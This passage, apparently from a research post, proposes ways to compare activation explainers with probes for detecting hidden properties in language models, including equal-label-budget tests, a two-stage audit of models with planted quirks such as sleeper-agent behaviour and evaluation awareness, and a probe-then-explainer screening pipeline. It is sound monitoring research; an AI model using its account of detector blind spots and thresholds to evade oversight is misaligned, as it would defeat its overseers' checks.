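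Haklay and colleagues checked whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so memory alone could not explain the agent's success. Researchers could test an explainer in a similar way by blending each activation with one from an unrelated prompt. If the explainer still gives the right answer when the original activation is completely replaced, the answer didn't come from that activation.

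Even a true description may be worthless. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, and proposes measuring how informative a description is:

informativeness = −ln(share of activations for which the description is true)

A description that fits every activation scores 0, one that fits half of them scores 0.69, and one that fits one in a thousand scores 6.9. The paper recommends testing whether people or models can pick a true description from equally specific false ones.

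### Detection with equal budgets

None of these benchmarks gives a probe and an explainer the same labels from zero upwards. A test that did so could have five steps:

1. Choose several properties with reliable labels, and include cases where the same words accompany different states of the model.
2. Draw sets of 0, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 labelled examples, with several draws of each size because a small set can be lucky.
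3. Give every set to both sides. It has to cover all training and every choice of layer, tokens, wording and threshold.
4. Freeze those choices, then score both sides on familiar data and on several kinds of shifted data.
5. Give the same sets to a classifier that reads only the text, and run the explainer again with activations from unrelated prompts.

A probe can still compete when no labeled examples are available. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe needed only two invented texts, and a language model can write training examples given only the name of a property. When thousands of labels are available, the explainer's developers should be free to train it further instead of only asking it a fixed question. If either method has several versions, evaluators should use validation data to choose one before the test, as in the quiver procedure for sparse autoencoders.

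Plotting the scores against the number of labels would show whether and where the probe overtakes the explainer. Suppose an oracle had an AUC of 0.78 without labels and a probe passed it at 50 labels. The oracle would then save a developer from labeling about 50 examples. Labeling that many requests to write malware takes less than an hour, but it may be impossible to label even 50 examples for a belief the model never expresses. On shifted data, the probe might need many more labels to overtake the oracle, or might never do so.

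In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of methods stayed the same from 3 to 50 examples, so testing with one number of examples was enough. This may be because most methods fed their output to the same language model. A probe depends more directly on its labels, so comparing it with other methods at only one number of examples could easily be misleading.

The test sets must also be large enough. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06, which is larger than many of the differences being measured. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about ±0.02. Measuring performance at a low false-positive rate requires even more negatives. With 200 negatives, the two or three highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for a 1% rate, so one unusual example can move it a long way. Ivanova and colleagues had as few as 32 validation conversations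 for Gemma's self-deletion task, and attribute the differences between methods' g-mean² scores on it to poor threshold tuning.

### Naming a property and then detecting it

Comparing detection under equal budgets still does not measure how well each method discovers unknown properties. A two-stage task would measure both. First, an auditor receives a model with an unknown property and must describe that property. Then the developers turn the description into a detector and score it on new transcripts with hidden labels.

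The first stage should compare the explainer with other ways of searching for an unnamed property, giving each method the same auditing agent, number of queries and amount of computation. It could also include a collection of ready-made probes for known problems. Some of the models should have no planted property, so that a tool that always reports something suspicious scores lower.

In the second stage, a language model would write examples with and without the named property, and the developers would train a probe on them. They could also ask the explainer about the property, and have a language model look for the property in the text. This stage gives an objective check on vague descriptions. If the planted property is harmful financial advice and the auditor reports only "finance", a probe trained on that description will flag every conversation about money. A lenient judge might have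 given the auditor partial credit, but the false alarms would show that the description was too broad.

*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, already covers the first stage of this test. One version of its auditing agent receives an activation oracle's answers for 50 fixed prompts, with five answers at each token. Another receives logit lens readings for 50 prompts. The oracle always gets the same default question, and the agent cannot use this tool to ask its own. This keeps the comparison simple but leaves out the oracle's ability to answer follow-up questions. The readings also come from different layers, layer 40 for the oracle and layer 50 for the lens.

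Szablewski and colleagues collected 240 guesses about each model's quirk, and two judges scored every guess. Success depended heavily on how a model acquired its quirk, so a fair first stage needs models trained in several ways. The second stage needs a property present in some transcripts and absent from others, such as evaluation awareness, which Donnelly and colleagues' model marks with a section sign.

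The first stage, in which auditors name the property, would probably limit the overall result. If they succeeded 14% of the time, about as often as they found the hidden motive with a natural language autoencoder, and a probe then caught 90% of the cases, the two stages would catch about 13% on average. Improving the probe to 99% would raise this only to 14%, while doubling the auditors' success rate would raise it to 25%.

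### A pipeline for a million transcripts

Once developers know what to look for, they may want to use both tools, with a probe screening every transcript and an explainer checking the ones the probe flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million transcripts are bad, that the probe catches 90% of the bad ones with a 1% false-positive rate, and that the explainer keeps 80% of the probe's true positives and 5% of its false positives.

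| Stage | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the explainer | 72 | about 500 | 13% |

The explainer reads only about 1% of the transcripts, and human reviewers receive 572 cases instead of roughly 10,000. Running the explainer alone on every transcript, with the same error rates, would cost about a hundred times as much and give reviewers 80 real cases among about 50,000 false ones.

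A fair test of the explainer compares the pipeline with a stricter probe that sends reviewers the same number of false alarms. If the probe's scores for bad and harmless transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold until it flags only 500 harmless transcripts would leave it catching about 62 of the bad ones. The stricter probe would also remove the 9,500 false alarms, so the explainer's contribution would be ten additional catches. Real scores may have longer tails than bell curves, in which case a stricter threshold could make the probe miss many more bad transcripts and the explainer would contribute more.

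The explainer's 5% false-positive rate must also be measured on transcripts that the probe has flagged. If honest discussions of fraud mislead both tools, the explainer might wrongly flag half of the probe's false positives, leaving 5,000 for people to read. The comparison should also test replacing the explainer with a language model that reads only the text, since such a model may make different mistakes from the probe and needs no access to activations.
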